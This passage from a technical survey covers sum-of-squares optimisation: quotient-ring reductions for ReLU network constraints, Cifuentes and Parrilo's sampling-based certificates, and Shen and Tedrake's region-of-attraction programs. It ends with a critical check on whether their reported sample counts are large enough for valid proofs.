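| Coefficients of equation multipliers | 910 | 0 |
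| Unknowns in inequality multipliers | 2,002 | 2,002 |
| Linear equations to satisfy | 1,820 | 955 |

The last row gives the number of coefficients that must match on the two sides of the certificate, one for each monomial of degree at most four. Each match is one equation, and only 955 of the 1,820 monomials are in normal form. At every step, an interior-point solver typically solves a dense linear system with one row per equation. Roughly halving the number of equations makes solving that system about seven times faster, by the cubic rule.

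Splitting the matrix by layers limits the reduction. A block for two neighbouring layers contains the equations of the later layer, but the equations of the earlier layer involve variables outside the block, so only the later layer's squares can be removed without linking the block to a third layer. In Newton and Papachristodoulou's network with eight neurons per layer, the largest block would shrink from 153 rows to 145.

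### Where ReLU equations miss a relation

The ideal of a ReLU network is usually its own radical, but not always. ReLU(ReLU(x)), with the equations y₁² = xy₁ and y₂² = y₁y₂, is an exception. The polynomial y₂(y₁ − x) is zero at every solution, because either y₁ = x, or y₁ = 0 and then y₂ = 0 too. But it contains no squares, so it is already in normal form, and since it is nonzero, it is not in the ideal.

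This happens because the second neuron's weighted sum is zero whenever y₁ = 0. The neuron's equation then becomes y₂² = 0, which has a repeated zero, like x² = 0. A nonzero bias in the second neuron prevents this. In general, the ideal equals its radical unless some choice of yᵢ = 0 or yᵢ = zᵢ for each earlier neuron makes a later neuron's weighted sum zero for every input. Networks with two or more hidden layers and no biases always contain such a case. The user can fix this by adding the missing relation, here y₂(y₁ − x) = 0, as an extra equation.

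Saturation functions benefit more from a Gröbner basis. Korda's encoding, with its extra variable λ, has the equations λ(y − 1) = 0 and (y + 1)(y − z + λ) = 0. If y ranks above λ, the leading terms are λy and y², which share y. Their pair produces

λ(λ − z + 1) = 0,

and with this third equation the basis is complete. The new equation has degree two, but deriving it from the original pair takes terms of degree three. A first-level program with constant multipliers for the two original equations therefore cannot use it. In this case the quotient-ring certificate is stronger at the first level as well as smaller.

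### Inequalities keep their multipliers

An equation allows a substitution because the polynomials on its two sides have the same value. An inequality such as y ≥ 0 restricts only the sign of a polynomial, so it still needs an SOS multiplier with its own Gram matrix. For the 10-neuron network, the 22 inequalities need one matrix each, with 13 rows per matrix. These matrices account for 2,002 of the 5,323 unknowns that remain in the table above.

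A slack variable s turns an inequality g ≥ 0 into the equation g = s². Doing this for all 22 inequalities raises the number of variables from 12 to 34. The equations are still a Gröbner basis if the slack variables rank highest, but the Gram matrix at half-degree 2 grows from 81 rows to 598, unless the program exploits the fact that the equations stay the same when any s changes sign. Nezvadovitz and Rosen conclude that slack variables largely cancel the savings on problems with many inequalities. Their method keeps explicit multipliers for the inequalities.

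## Replacing the algebra with sample points

To check whether two polynomials are equal wherever the given equations hold, a program can compare their values at suitable points of the variety instead of rewriting them with a Gröbner basis. Cifuentes and Parrilo turned this idea into a complete method.

### Matching values instead of coefficients

Two polynomials of degree two in one variable are equal if they agree at three different points. The search for a Gram matrix of 2x² + 2x + 1 can therefore use values instead of coefficients. As before, a matrix Q with rows (a, b) and (b, c) gives a + 2bx + cx². The polynomial has the values 1, 1 and 5 at x = −1, 0 and 1, which gives

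a − 2b + c = 1, a = 1, a + 2b + c = 5.

The solution a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 is the same matrix that comparing coefficients gives.

*From coefficients to samples* (Löfberg and Parrilo, 2004) proposed sampling for polynomials in any number of variables without constraints. A polynomial of degree 2d in n variables has up to C(n + 2d, 2d) coefficients, so a program for such polynomials needs at least that many sample points. Sampling leaves the bounds unchanged and improves only the numerical computation.

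Cifuentes and Parrilo take the sample points from a variety, the set of points where all the given equations hold, so the program needs neither equation multipliers nor a Gröbner basis.

### The procedure

The user supplies the polynomial p, a degree bound d and a way to draw random points from the variety. The method then has five steps:

1. Draw S random points z₁, …, z_S on the variety. They may be real or complex.
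2. Evaluate every monomial of degree at most d at each point and collect the values in a matrix, with separate columns for real and imaginary parts. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions and measures the size of each. Directions of size zero correspond to polynomials that vanish at all the samples, and they drop out. The others give an orthogonal basis u(x).
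3. Test whether S is large enough. If not, draw more points.
4. Solve the semidefinite program that looks for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues and p(z) = u(z)ᵀQu(z) at every sample z.
5. Draw a fresh point and check that p and F = uᵀQu agree there as well. If they don't, start again with new samples.

To find a lower bound on p, the program replaces p with p − γ and maximises γ. The dual solution assigns a weight to each sample. If p has a unique minimiser and the dual matrix has rank one, the weighted sum of the samples is that minimiser.

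Cifuentes and Parrilo call the result of step 4 a pre-certificate, because it only ensures that p and F agree at the samples.

### Why finitely many points can be enough

Let L be the space spanned by all products of two basis polynomials, treated as functions on the variety, and let D be its dimension. A sample set is poised for L if the zero function is the only member of L that vanishes at every sample.

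Suppose the samples are poised and p belongs to L. F also belongs to L because it is a combination of products of basis polynomials, so p − F belongs to L too. Since p − F vanishes at every sample and the samples are poised, it is zero on the whole variety. At any real point x of the variety, p(x) therefore equals F(x), which is a sum of squares of real numbers. Hence p(x) ≥ 0, and the pre-certificate is a certificate.

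The proof fails if p lies outside L. For example, on the real line with d = 1, the cubic x² − 10(x³ − x) has the same values as x² at −1, 0 and 1, but at x = 2 it equals −56. Those three points are poised only for polynomials of degree two, so they can't distinguish this cubic from x². The fresh point in step 5 would reveal the error. Nezvadovitz and Rosen guard against this failure earlier by including the values of p in the matrix they use to test the samples.

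At a complex point a square can be negative or non-real, so the equation p(z) = F(z) does not determine the sign of p there. Complex samples are used only to show that p and F are the same function. Cifuentes and Parrilo allow them because complex points on a variety are much easier to compute than real ones. Each complex point also gives two real equations, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part.

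Real samples have a different advantage. For the equation x⁴ + x²y² + y² − 1 = 0 from the previous section, they all lie on the unit circle, so a program built from them leaves out the two complex lines, which don't matter for a claim about real points.

### How many points

On an irreducible variety, D random real points or D/2 random complex points (rounded up) are enough. If the points drawn so far are not poised, L contains a polynomial q that vanishes at all of them but not on the whole variety. Because the variety is irreducible, the zeros of q on it form a subset of lower dimension, which a random point misses with probability one. The next real point therefore rules out q and adds one independent equation, while a complex point adds two. Once there are D independent equations, no such q remains. Fewer than D equations are never enough, because a member of L has D free coefficients.

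The user usually doesn't know D in advance, but it is at most C(n + 2d, 2d), the number of monomials. If every component of the variety has dimension k, D is also at most the variety's degree times C(k + 2d, 2d). The degree is the number of complex points where a random linear space of dimension n − k meets the variety.

The rank test in step 3 removes the need to know D exactly. It uses a matrix with one column for each sample, plus one for the conjugate of each complex sample. Each column lists the values at its point of all products of two basis polynomials. By the argument above, each new column raises the rank by one until the rank reaches D. So once the rank is smaller than the number of columns, it equals D and the samples are poised. Until then, more samples may be needed. The test doesn't have to compute all the products, because the inner product of two columns is the square of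 the inner product of the corresponding values of u.

The guarantees that hold "with probability one" assume exact arithmetic. A computer draws its points from a finite set of floating-point numbers and has to decide which singular values count as zero. For example, in exact arithmetic, the products 1, x and x² evaluated at the points 0, h and 2h give a matrix of rank 3 for any nonzero h. But with h = 10⁻⁸, the smallest singular value is about 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a rounding error, so software may report rank 2 and wrongly accept the samples. The fresh-point test has the same weakness, since the program can only check whether the difference between p and F is below some tolerance. Cifuentes and Parrilo say that floating-point versions of these tests have a nonzero probability of error.

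### Rotations of the plane

Cifuentes and Parrilo demonstrate the method on the rotation matrices from the previous section, with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the claim that p = 4c − 2ad − 2bc + 3 is never negative. They set the degree bound to 1 and use three complex samples. In each of them a = d and b = −c, and the remaining values are:

| Sample | c | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −1.2 − 0.4i | −0.6 + 0.8i | 1.32 + 2.24i |
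| z₂ | −0.6 − 0.8i | −1.2 + 0.4i | −2.52 + 0.64i |
| z₃ | −0.75 − 0.25i | −0.75 + 0.25i | 0.5i |

The five monomials of degree at most one are 1, a, b, c and d. Because a = d and b = −c at every sample, the matrix of their sampled values has rank 3. The singular value decomposition therefore returns three basis polynomials. These are combinations of 1, c and d, and using 1, c and d directly makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

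The six products of these polynomials are 1, c, d, c², cd and d². Since c² + d² = 1 on the variety, only five are independent, so D = 5 and at least three complex points are needed. Three points and their conjugates give six columns. The rank is 5, so the samples pass the test.

The symmetric matrix Q has six unknown entries, and the samples provide five independent equations. One free parameter t remains, because adding t(1 − c² − d²) to F changes none of its values on the variety. The possible matrices have rows

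(1 + t, 2, 0), (2, 4 − t, 0) and (0, 0, −t).

The last diagonal entry requires t ≤ 0. The determinant of the upper left block is t(3 − t), which requires t ≥ 0. Only t = 0 is left, and it gives

F = (2c + 1)².

In the notation of Cifuentes and Parrilo, where X₂₁ is the lower left entry of the matrix, this is (2X₂₁ + 1)². The Gröbner basis leads to the same square, but sampling does not require writing down or simplifying the equations.

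With only z₁ and z₂, the program would accept any claim. At both points, c + d + 1.8 is 0.4i or −0.4i, so the polynomial 6.25(c + d + 1.8)² equals −1. The program would accept this as a proof that −1 is a sum of squares. The rank test prevents this mistake because two points and their conjugates give four columns of rank 4, so D could be larger than 4. At z₃, the same polynomial equals 0.5625, so adding the third sample rules out the false proof.

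### A missed component

Drawing more points doesn't help if they all come from one part of the variety. Cifuentes and Parrilo give the example x₂² = 1, which describes the two lines x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Let p = x₁² − x₂ + 1, with samples (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, all from the first line. On that line p equals x₁², so the pre-certificate F = x₁² matches p at every sample. But on the second line p equals x₁² + 2, so the pre-certificate is wrong there.

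The claim p ≥ 0 happens to be true in this example. It has the correct certificate

x₁² − x₂ + 1 = x₁² + ½(1 − x₂)² − ½(x₂² − 1).

But the same samples lead the program to accept the false claim that x₁² + x₂ − 1 is nonnegative. This polynomial also equals x₁² on the first line, and it is −2 at (0, −1).

Neither test catches this. With d = 1, the products span a space of dimension 5 on the two lines together but only 3 on a single line. Four samples from the first line therefore give four columns of rank 3, which passes the rank test. A fresh point from the first line also agrees with F. Both tests rely on the fact that a nonzero polynomial vanishes only on a small part of an irreducible variety. The two lines together form a reducible variety, and 1 − x₂ vanishes on one whole line but is nonzero on the other.

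If the user can draw points from each component, they can either prove the claim on each component separately or put enough points from every component into a single program. For the single program, D/2 random complex points per component always suffice. Both approaches take more work as the number of components grows. This affects networks because the equation y(y − z) = 0 of a ReLU neuron also describes two pieces.

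### Where the points come from

The easiest case is a variety with a parametrisation, a formula that turns arbitrary numbers into points of the variety. For rotation matrices of any size, the Cayley formula (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ does this for matrices A with Aᵀ = −A. For the plane it gives

c = 2t/(1 + t²), d = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²),

where t can be any number except i and −i. Cifuentes and Parrilo note that a variety parametrised in this way is always irreducible, so the samples can't miss a component.

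To sample a variety defined by a single equation h = 0, the user only needs to solve polynomials in one variable. The user picks a random line u + tv and finds all roots t of h(u + tv) = 0, including complex ones. In the two-line example, the line (t, 2t) turns x₂² = 1 into 4t² = 1, whose roots ½ and −½ give the points (½, 1) and (−½, −1), one on each component. With more equations, the user replaces the line with a random linear space of complementary dimension. This space meets a variety of dimension k in finitely many points, with at least one on every component of that dimension. The user doesn't learn which point belongs to which component, but can repeat the slicing to get more points on all of them.

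Finding these intersections for a system of equations calls for homotopy continuation, a numerical method that starts from a simpler system with known solutions and follows them as the simple equations gradually change into the given ones. Programs such as Bertini can also use it to sort the points by component, which usually takes more computation than finding them.

Cifuentes and Parrilo tried this on the cyclic 9-roots equations, a standard test system in nine variables. The system has 6,156 isolated solutions and a two-dimensional solution set, and they set out to prove that the two-dimensional set contains no real points. Bertini took 2 hours and 45 minutes to split this set into three pairs of conjugate components. Drawing the 31 complex samples needed for each component took less than a second. On the first component, the program found a sum of squares equal to −1 in 0.74 seconds,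 which rules out real points there. Similar certificates ruled them out on the other two. Macaulay2 ran out of memory after five hours while computing a Gröbner basis for the whole system.

The method offers nothing new for isolated solutions. Each is its own component, so the method reduces to evaluating p at every solution.

### What the solver gains

Each real sample gives one linear equation in Q, whose coefficient matrix u(z)u(z)ᵀ has rank one. A complex sample gives two equations, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part, with coefficient matrices of rank at most two. According to Löfberg and Parrilo, building the linear system at each interior-point step takes on the order of N³ operations with rank-one data and N⁴ with unstructured data, where N is the number of equations. They add that the usual coefficient equations are sparse, so a good solver needs fewer than N⁴ operations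 for those too. The low rank reduces the work only if the solver is written to use it, as SDPT3 and DSDP are.

The orthogonal basis can make the program less sensitive to rounding, but the effect depends on where the samples lie. For polynomials on an interval, the Chebyshev points, which crowd towards the two ends, are close to optimal. In several variables, nobody knows the best locations. Löfberg and Parrilo warn that random points, though easily poised, can have poor numerical properties. Nezvadovitz and Rosen suggest spreading the samples around the best available guess at the optimum.

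The program also needs only the values of p at the samples, not its expansion into monomials. Cifuentes and Parrilo illustrate this with the n × n matrices X for which Xⁿ = 0, where the determinant of X + I is always 1. This determinant has on the order of n! terms when expanded, but at a sample the matrix entries are numbers, and Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in about n³ operations. Samples are easy to produce: take a random triangular matrix with zeros on the diagonal and apply a change of basis. The value is 1 at every sample, and the certificate is 1².

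The method also works when the defining equations are unknown. For example, tensors of rank at most k (arrays of numbers built from k simple products) are easy to generate, but the equations that describe them are very complicated. Cifuentes and Parrilo looked for the closest rank-one tensor to a given 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 array. With 49 complex samples, the program proved that every rank-one tensor is at least 42.1216 away, and it recovered one at exactly that distance.

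### The timings

Cifuentes and Parrilo also solved the Procrustes and trace ratio problems with samples. The times below are in seconds, and those for the sampled program include constructing the basis and testing the samples:

| Problem | n, k | Equation-based | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 4, 2 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Procrustes | 7, 5 | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes | 10, 8 | 124.43 | 5.07 |
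| Trace ratio | 4, 2 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Trace ratio | 7, 5 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Trace ratio | 10, 8 | 58.17 | 1.18 |

For the largest problems, the sampled program was about 25 times faster on Procrustes and 49 times faster on the trace ratio.

The comparison with the equation-based program depends on how the user sets up the multipliers. For Procrustes with n = 10 and k = 8, no linear equation relates the entries of X, so both programs have a Gram matrix with 81 rows. The equation-based program adds a multiplier with 81 coefficients for each of the 36 equations in XᵀX = I. Multiplying these multipliers by the equations produces cubic terms, and 30,441 coefficients have to match, compared with only 3,285 independent equations in the sampled program.

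Here, 36 constant multipliers would have proved the same bound, because the 36 equations and their combinations are the only polynomials of degree two that vanish on the variety. A program with constant multipliers has 3,321 coefficients to match, so it is nearly as small as the sampled one. The timings therefore mainly reflect the time added by linear multipliers that the proof didn't need. Sampling leaves these out automatically, but a user who works with equations has to know that they are unnecessary.

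### Sampling a larger variety

Shen and Tedrake applied the method to dynamical systems in 2020, and Shen's thesis from the same year includes results for a robot with 32 states. According to Nezvadovitz and Rosen, sampled programs have since remained mostly limited to small, dense problems on irreducible varieties. AutoTight, published by Dümbgen and colleagues in 2024, instead uses samples to find useful equations, which it adds to ordinary programs for a family of related problems. This avoids drawing new samples for each problem but gives up the smaller matrix.

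Nezvadovitz and Rosen keep the smaller matrix without sampling every component. They leave out the equations that split the variety into many components, draw samples from the larger variety that the other equations describe, and give each omitted equation an ordinary multiplier. Inequalities also keep their multipliers, and the samples don't have to satisfy the inequalities. Multiplying by the omitted constraints raises the degree of the terms, so the samples must be poised for a higher degree.

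Their example minimises a polynomial of degree six on two circles, with x₃ = 1 on one and x₃ = −1 on the other. The minimum lies on the first circle, so a program with samples from the second alone would miss it. Without the equation x₃² = 1, the two circles become part of a single irreducible surface. All three versions of the program find the same minimum:

| Program | Rows of Gram matrix | Equations |
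|---|---|---|
| Equation multipliers | 20 | 84 |
| Samples from both circles | 12 | 24 |
| Samples from the larger surface | 16 | 73 |

Sampling also interferes with splitting the matrix into blocks. An equation at a sample point sums the contributions of all the blocks, so it links even blocks that share no variables. Nezvadovitz and Rosen separate them again with unknown polynomials in the shared variables. For example, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + 2x₂x₃ + x₃² can be divided into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² and 2x₂x₃ + x₃², but the second part is not a sum of squares. Moving x₂² from the first part to the second turns them into (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₂ + x₃)². The program searches for such transfers, and each block then needs samples only for its own variables.

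Nezvadovitz and Rosen tested the combined method on matching two clouds of 40 points each, where any point in one cloud may correspond to any point in the other. This gives 1,600 yes-or-no variables and a variety with 2¹⁶⁰⁰ components. Each block contains only one of these variables, so 142 samples are enough. On a laptop, building the program took 8 seconds and solving it took 40. The best solution found was provably within 0.073 per cent of optimal, measured against the square of the scene's diameter. For comparison, they cite an earlier hand-designed program that took 377 seconds for 20 candidate matches and ran out of memory at 100. Those results come from a different publication, so differences in hardware and problem data may explain some of the gap.

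## Estimating a region of attraction without multipliers

Shen and Tedrake rewrote the Lyapunov stability conditions so that the only constraint is an equation, which the sampling method can handle without multipliers. None of their test systems contains a neural network.

### Lyapunov functions and sublevel sets

Take a system whose state x changes at the rate ẋ = f(x), with an equilibrium at the origin, so that f(0) = 0. A Lyapunov function V for this system has to be zero at the origin, positive everywhere else and decreasing over time. By the chain rule, its rate of change at a state x is

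V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x),

so nobody has to compute a trajectory to check that V decreases. It is enough to prove that V̇ is negative at every state of interest except the origin.

Lyapunov functions are modeled on the energy of a damped pendulum. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the rate of change of this energy as −b times the squared angular velocity, where b is the damping. The rate is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest, so a convergence proof based on energy needs an extra argument that isn't needed for a function V whose time derivative V̇ is strictly negative away from the origin.

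Many systems return to the equilibrium only from some starting states, and V̇ is then negative only in part of the state space. Starting in that part doesn't guarantee convergence, because a trajectory can leave it while V is still falling. But a trajectory can leave a sublevel set, the set of states with V(x) < ρ, only if V rises to ρ. If this set is bounded and V̇ is negative throughout it except at the origin, every trajectory that starts there converges to the origin. The set then lies inside the region of attraction, and verifying these conditions for a larger ρ establishes a larger part of that region. If the sublevel set has several separate pieces, only the piece around the origin matters.

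Tedrake's simplest example is ẋ = −x + x³. With V = x²,

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and zero at x = ±1, which are equilibria. The largest valid ρ is therefore 1, and the interval from −1 to 1 is the exact region of attraction.

### Four programs for the largest sublevel set

Shen and Tedrake assume that V is known and look for the largest ρ. They compare four programs, which they label IE, E, Q and S.

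Program IE encodes the inequality directly. It looks for an SOS multiplier λ such that

λ(V − ρ) − V̇ is SOS.

Inside the sublevel set, V − ρ is negative, so −V̇ must be at least λ(ρ − V), which is nonnegative. This guarantees only that V̇ ≤ 0. Subtracting a small multiple of xᵀx from −V̇ + λ(V − ρ) makes the inequality strict. The unknowns λ and ρ multiply each other, so the program is bilinear rather than convex. To find the largest ρ that works, the user has to fix ρ, solve the program, and repeat with other values.

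Program E uses an equation instead. For a fixed positive integer d, it maximises ρ subject to

(xᵀx)ᵈ(V − ρ) − λV̇ is SOS,

where λ can be any polynomial. Now ρ multiplies only a known polynomial, so a single convex program finds its best value. The certificate shows that V is at least ρ wherever V̇ is zero, except possibly at the origin. Parrilo's thesis already contained this program, but without a proof that it gives a region of attraction.

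Program Q removes λ by working in the quotient ring of the equation V̇ = 0. It maximises ρ subject to

(xᵀx)ᵈ(V − ρ) = n(x)ᵀQn(x) wherever V̇(x) = 0,

where Q has no negative eigenvalues and n(x) is a basis of normal forms. Program S imposes the same equation only at sample points xᵢ with V̇(xᵢ) = 0.

In the one-dimensional example, each program needs only a line of algebra. For IE with ρ = 1, the multiplier λ = 2x² makes the expression zero. For E with d = 1 and λ = ½, the expression is

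x²(x² − ρ) + x²(1 − x²) = (1 − ρ)x²,

which is SOS exactly when ρ ≤ 1. For Q, the equation V̇ = 0 means x⁴ ≡ x², and the left-hand side again becomes (1 − ρ)x². For S, the only points to sample are −1, 0 and 1. At 1 and −1 the left-hand side is 1 − ρ, which can't be negative, so ρ is at most 1. At 0 both sides can be zero for any ρ. A program with 0 as its only sample would accept an arbitrarily large ρ.

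### Why it is enough to check where V̇ is zero

The equation-based programs prove that V ≥ ρ at every state x ≠ 0 where V̇ = 0. Shen and Tedrake prove that this implies V̇ < 0 inside the sublevel set, if V̇ is also negative near the origin.

Suppose instead that V̇ is zero or positive at some state y ≠ 0 in the piece of the sublevel set around the origin. A path inside this piece connects y to the origin, so it enters a small ball around the origin in which V̇ is negative except at the origin. Since V̇ is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the path before the path enters the ball. At that point V is below ρ and the state is not the origin, which contradicts the program's result.

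The argument also works for a discrete-time system x ↦ f(x), with V(f(x)) − V(x) in place of V̇. The state can't jump to another connected component of the sublevel set, because a continuous f maps the component containing the origin to a connected set that also contains the origin.

Shen and Tedrake require the Hessian of V̇ (its matrix of second derivatives) to be negative definite at the origin, which ensures that V̇ is negative nearby. Without such a condition, the programs can certify an unstable system. For ẋ = x − x³ and V = x², V̇ is the negative of V̇ in the example above, so it is zero at the same three points. Program E again returns ρ = 1, now with λ = −½, although trajectories move away from the origin.

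The Hessian condition is sufficient but not necessary. One of Shen and Tedrake's own test systems, the Ninja star, fails it because its linear approximation at the origin is zero. Its dynamics can be written as

f = (U − 1)∇U with U = 100x₁⁴ − 384x₁²x₂² + 400x₂⁴,

and V = x₁² + x₂² then gives V̇ = 8U(U − 1). U is positive except at the origin, so V̇ is negative wherever U lies between 0 and 1. That includes every state close to the origin, and the proof still works.

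V̇ is also zero at the origin, so the factor (xᵀx)ᵈ is included to let both sides be zero there. Without it, the left-hand side at x = 0 would be −ρ, and the best possible ρ would be 0. In practice, a root-finder may return a point very close to the origin instead of the origin itself. V is almost zero at such a point, so including it would force ρ down to almost zero, making the result safe but too small to be useful.

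### Dynamics that are only partly known

Suppose f(x) = f₀(x) + δ(x), where f₀ is a known polynomial and δ is an unknown function that lies between two polynomials α and β. The usual method treats δ as an additional variable and brings the inequality (α − δ)(β − δ) ≤ 0 into the certificate with a multiplier. Shen and Tedrake avoid both the extra variable and the multiplier. V̇ depends linearly on δ, so if it is negative for δ = α and δ = β, it is negative for every value in between. The user solves the program once for each extreme and keeps the smaller ρ.

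Tedrake's version of the one-dimensional example has the dynamics ẋ = −x + ax³, where a is between ¾ and 3/2. With V = x², the largest ρ is 1/a, which is 4/3 when a = ¾ and ⅔ when a = 3/2. The set x² < ⅔ is therefore safe for every allowed a, even if a varies over time. If k uncertain terms vary independently, the user has to check every combination of their extremes, which takes 2ᵏ programs.

Shen warns that the proof doesn't carry over directly to discrete-time systems, because V(f₀ + δ) is not linear in δ. If V is convex, such as a positive definite quadratic, checking the two extremes is still enough, because a convex function on a line segment is largest at one of the ends.

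Shen and Tedrake applied this to a simple model of a car that tracks a curved path. They designed the controller for a curvature of 1 and let the true curvature vary between 0.8 and 1.2. The tighter curve gave the smaller region, so that region is the safe one for the whole range. Their plot also shows starting states from which the car fails to converge, which they take as evidence that the estimate is tight.

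### Robots with joints

The motion of a robot made of rigid links follows an equation of the form

M(q)q̈ = F(q, q̇),

where q contains the positions and joint angles and M is the mass matrix. Solving for the accelerations q̈ requires the inverse of M, and both M and F contain sines and cosines. The resulting f is not a polynomial. A common workaround is a Taylor expansion, which introduces an error and becomes difficult to compute for larger systems. For a chain of links on a cart, Shen and Tedrake report that a third-order expansion failed at four links with the software SymPy and at five with Matlab.

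The alternative method first makes M and F polynomials by the standard substitution, which replaces each angle θ with two variables, s = sin θ and c = cos θ, and adds the equation s² + c² = 1. It keeps the equation of motion as it is, which avoids inverting M symbolically. At a sample point, M and F are arrays of numbers, so solving a linear system gives the accelerations. Each sample must satisfy the circle equations, the equation of motion and V̇ = 0.

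The accelerations don't have to appear in the Gram matrix's basis, because the state determines them and V doesn't depend on them. A program with multipliers would need variables for them (ten for nine links on a cart) and a multiplier for each equation.

### What Shen and Tedrake computed

They first compared programs IE, E and S on three polynomial systems. The Van der Pol oscillator is a two-state benchmark with a known region of attraction. The Ninja star also has two states, but its dynamics have degree seven and coefficients of very different sizes. The Pendubot is a two-link robot with four states, for which they used a third-order Taylor expansion and a Lyapunov function of degree six from earlier work.

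| | Van der Pol | Ninja star | Pendubot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix rows, IE and E | 45 | 220 | 495 |
| Gram matrix rows, S | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Equations, E | 152 | 632 | 4,840 |
| Samples, S | 29 | 78 | 118 |
| Time, IE | 0.09 s | numerical error | numerical error |
| Time, E | 0.07 s | numerical error | 217.96 s |
| Time, S | 0.01 s | 0.13 s | 0.33 s |

All three programs gave nearly the same region for the Van der Pol oscillator. On the Ninja star, only program S returned a result, which Shen and Tedrake describe as tight. On the Pendubot, program S was 660 times faster than program E and returned a larger region.

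Shen and Tedrake's largest system was a cart with a chain of links that the controller has to balance upright. The controller applies a force to the cart and a torque at every link except the last. They used the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design method, to get both the controller and a quadratic V in the ordinary coordinates. They then converted both using small-angle approximations, such as replacing θ with sin θ, so the analysis applies to the converted controller, not the original.

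| Links | Variables after the substitution | Physical states | Gram matrix rows | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 78 | 179 | 23.67 s |
| 5 | 17 | 12 | 171 | 390 | 178.78 s |
| 7 | 23 | 16 | 300 | 690 | 478.37 s |
| 9 | 29 | 20 | 465 | 1,390 | 723.03 s |

The nine-link system has 29 states in the paper because each link's angle is represented by a sine and a cosine. The physical state has 20 variables, ten positions or angles and ten velocities. This is still more than the 10 to 15 states that Shen and Tedrake give as the usual limit for SOS methods.

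The abstract of Shen's thesis mentions a robot with 32 states, but the table in the thesis also stops at nine links and 29 variables. A cart with N links has 3N + 2 variables after the substitution, so 32 variables would fit a cart with ten links, which has 22 physical states. The thesis gives no matrix size, sample count or time for such a system.

### How much of the speed-up comes from sampling

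For the three polynomial systems, programs Q and E give the same ρ when both have the same degree limit. This follows from the result of Bortolotti and colleagues, because the only equation is V̇ = 0 and a single polynomial is always a Gröbner basis. Shen and Tedrake's claim that program Q is intrinsically stronger than program E therefore doesn't hold in this case.

For the Pendubot, the numbers of unknowns and equations in the table imply that program E used a multiplier of degree eight, with 495 coefficients. V̇ also has degree eight, so their product has degree 16 and requires a 495-row matrix. Program S stops at degree eight. If program E were held to the same limit, it would need only a constant multiplier, a 70-row matrix and at most 495 equations, while a sampled program with enough points would have 494 equations. The factor of 660 therefore comes mostly from the choice of multiplier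 and the number of samples, and very little from replacing algebra with samples.

The larger region is also unexpected. Program E at degree 16 includes every certificate that program Q has at degree eight, barring special cases such as a repeated factor in V̇, so in exact arithmetic E's ρ should be at least as large as Q's. Numerical error in the 495-row program could explain why E's ρ was smaller. Program S could also have returned too large a ρ because it had too few samples.

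### Are there enough samples?

Program S is equivalent to program Q only if the samples are poised, which requires D independent equations, one for each independent product of two basis polynomials. Shen and Tedrake say that very few samples are needed in practice, usually far fewer than the number of entries in the Gram matrix. They do not compare their sample counts with D, so the comparison below is a new calculation from their published numbers.

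The Pendubot's basis consists of the 70 monomials of degree at most four in four variables. Their products give the 495 monomials of degree at most eight. V has degree six and f has degree three, so V̇ has degree eight. The only polynomials of degree at most eight that vanish on the variety are constant multiples of V̇, so D = 495 − 1 = 494, and the program needs 494 real or 247 complex samples.

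For the nine-link cart, the physical state has 20 dimensions, and V̇ = 0 reduces this to 19. A variety of dimension 19 has a set of 19 coordinates that satisfy no polynomial equation among themselves. The monomials of degree at most four in those coordinates are therefore linearly independent, and there are C(23, 4) = 8,855 of them, so D is at least 8,855.

| System | Reported samples | Real points needed | Complex points needed |
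|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 29 | 44 | 22 |
| Ninja star | 78 | 70 | at least 62 |
| Pendubot | 118 | 494 | 247 |
| Cart, 1 link | 45 | at least 35 | at least 18 |
| Cart, 3 links | 179 | at least 330 | at least 165 |
| Cart, 4 links | 298 | at least 715 | at least 358 |
| Cart, 9 links | 1,390 | at least 8,855 | at least 4,428 |

The Ninja star needs fewer real points because all its real samples away from the origin lie on the curve U = 1. Its 78 samples are enough if they are real. The Van der Pol oscillator has enough samples only if they are complex. The Pendubot and the carts with four or more links have too few samples, whether real or complex. The samples were probably real, since the tables list one equation per sample and a complex sample gives two.

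Using symmetry would not reduce the number of points required for the Pendubot to 118. If reversing the sign of the state leaves V and V̇ unchanged, a program can restrict its search to polynomials with the same symmetry, which would lower the requirement to 294 real or 147 complex points.

Neither the paper nor the thesis explains the low counts. Both describe a test for sufficient samples that checks the rank of a matrix of monomial values. If that matrix contained only the basis monomials and not their products, 70 well-chosen samples would pass the test for the Pendubot. A loose tolerance for deciding which singular values are zero could also have ended the sampling early. Shen and Tedrake link to their source code, S4VC, where a reader could look for the test they used.

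Too few samples make the result unsafe, because each missing equation gives the program more freedom to raise ρ. In the extreme case, the Gram matrix has at least as many rows as there are samples, and the basis values at the samples are linearly independent. A matrix Q without negative eigenvalues can then match any nonnegative values at the samples, so the program returns the smallest V(xᵢ) among them, which is a test result and not a proof. The Pendubot program, with 118 samples and 70 rows, lies between this extreme case and a valid certificate.

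On the published numbers, the results for the Pendubot and the larger carts are therefore estimates, not proofs of stability, though they may still be correct. The proof that it is enough to check where V̇ is zero doesn't depend on the sample counts, so a new run with more samples could settle the question. The program would be small for the Pendubot, but for the nine-link cart the number of equations would grow by a factor of at least 6.4. If solving the linear system at each step takes most of the time, the run time would rise from twelve minutes to about two days under the cubic rule.

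### A later use that returned a false bound

Bhat and Nguyen, in *Stability Verification Using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, repeated the Van der Pol experiment as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. Their system is

ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂(x₁² − 1),

and their V has degree four. The sampled program took 0.034 seconds with 11 real samples and returned ρ = 1.0098. The program with inequality multipliers took 1.04 seconds and returned 0.9998. They suggest that sampling may give a less conservative region.

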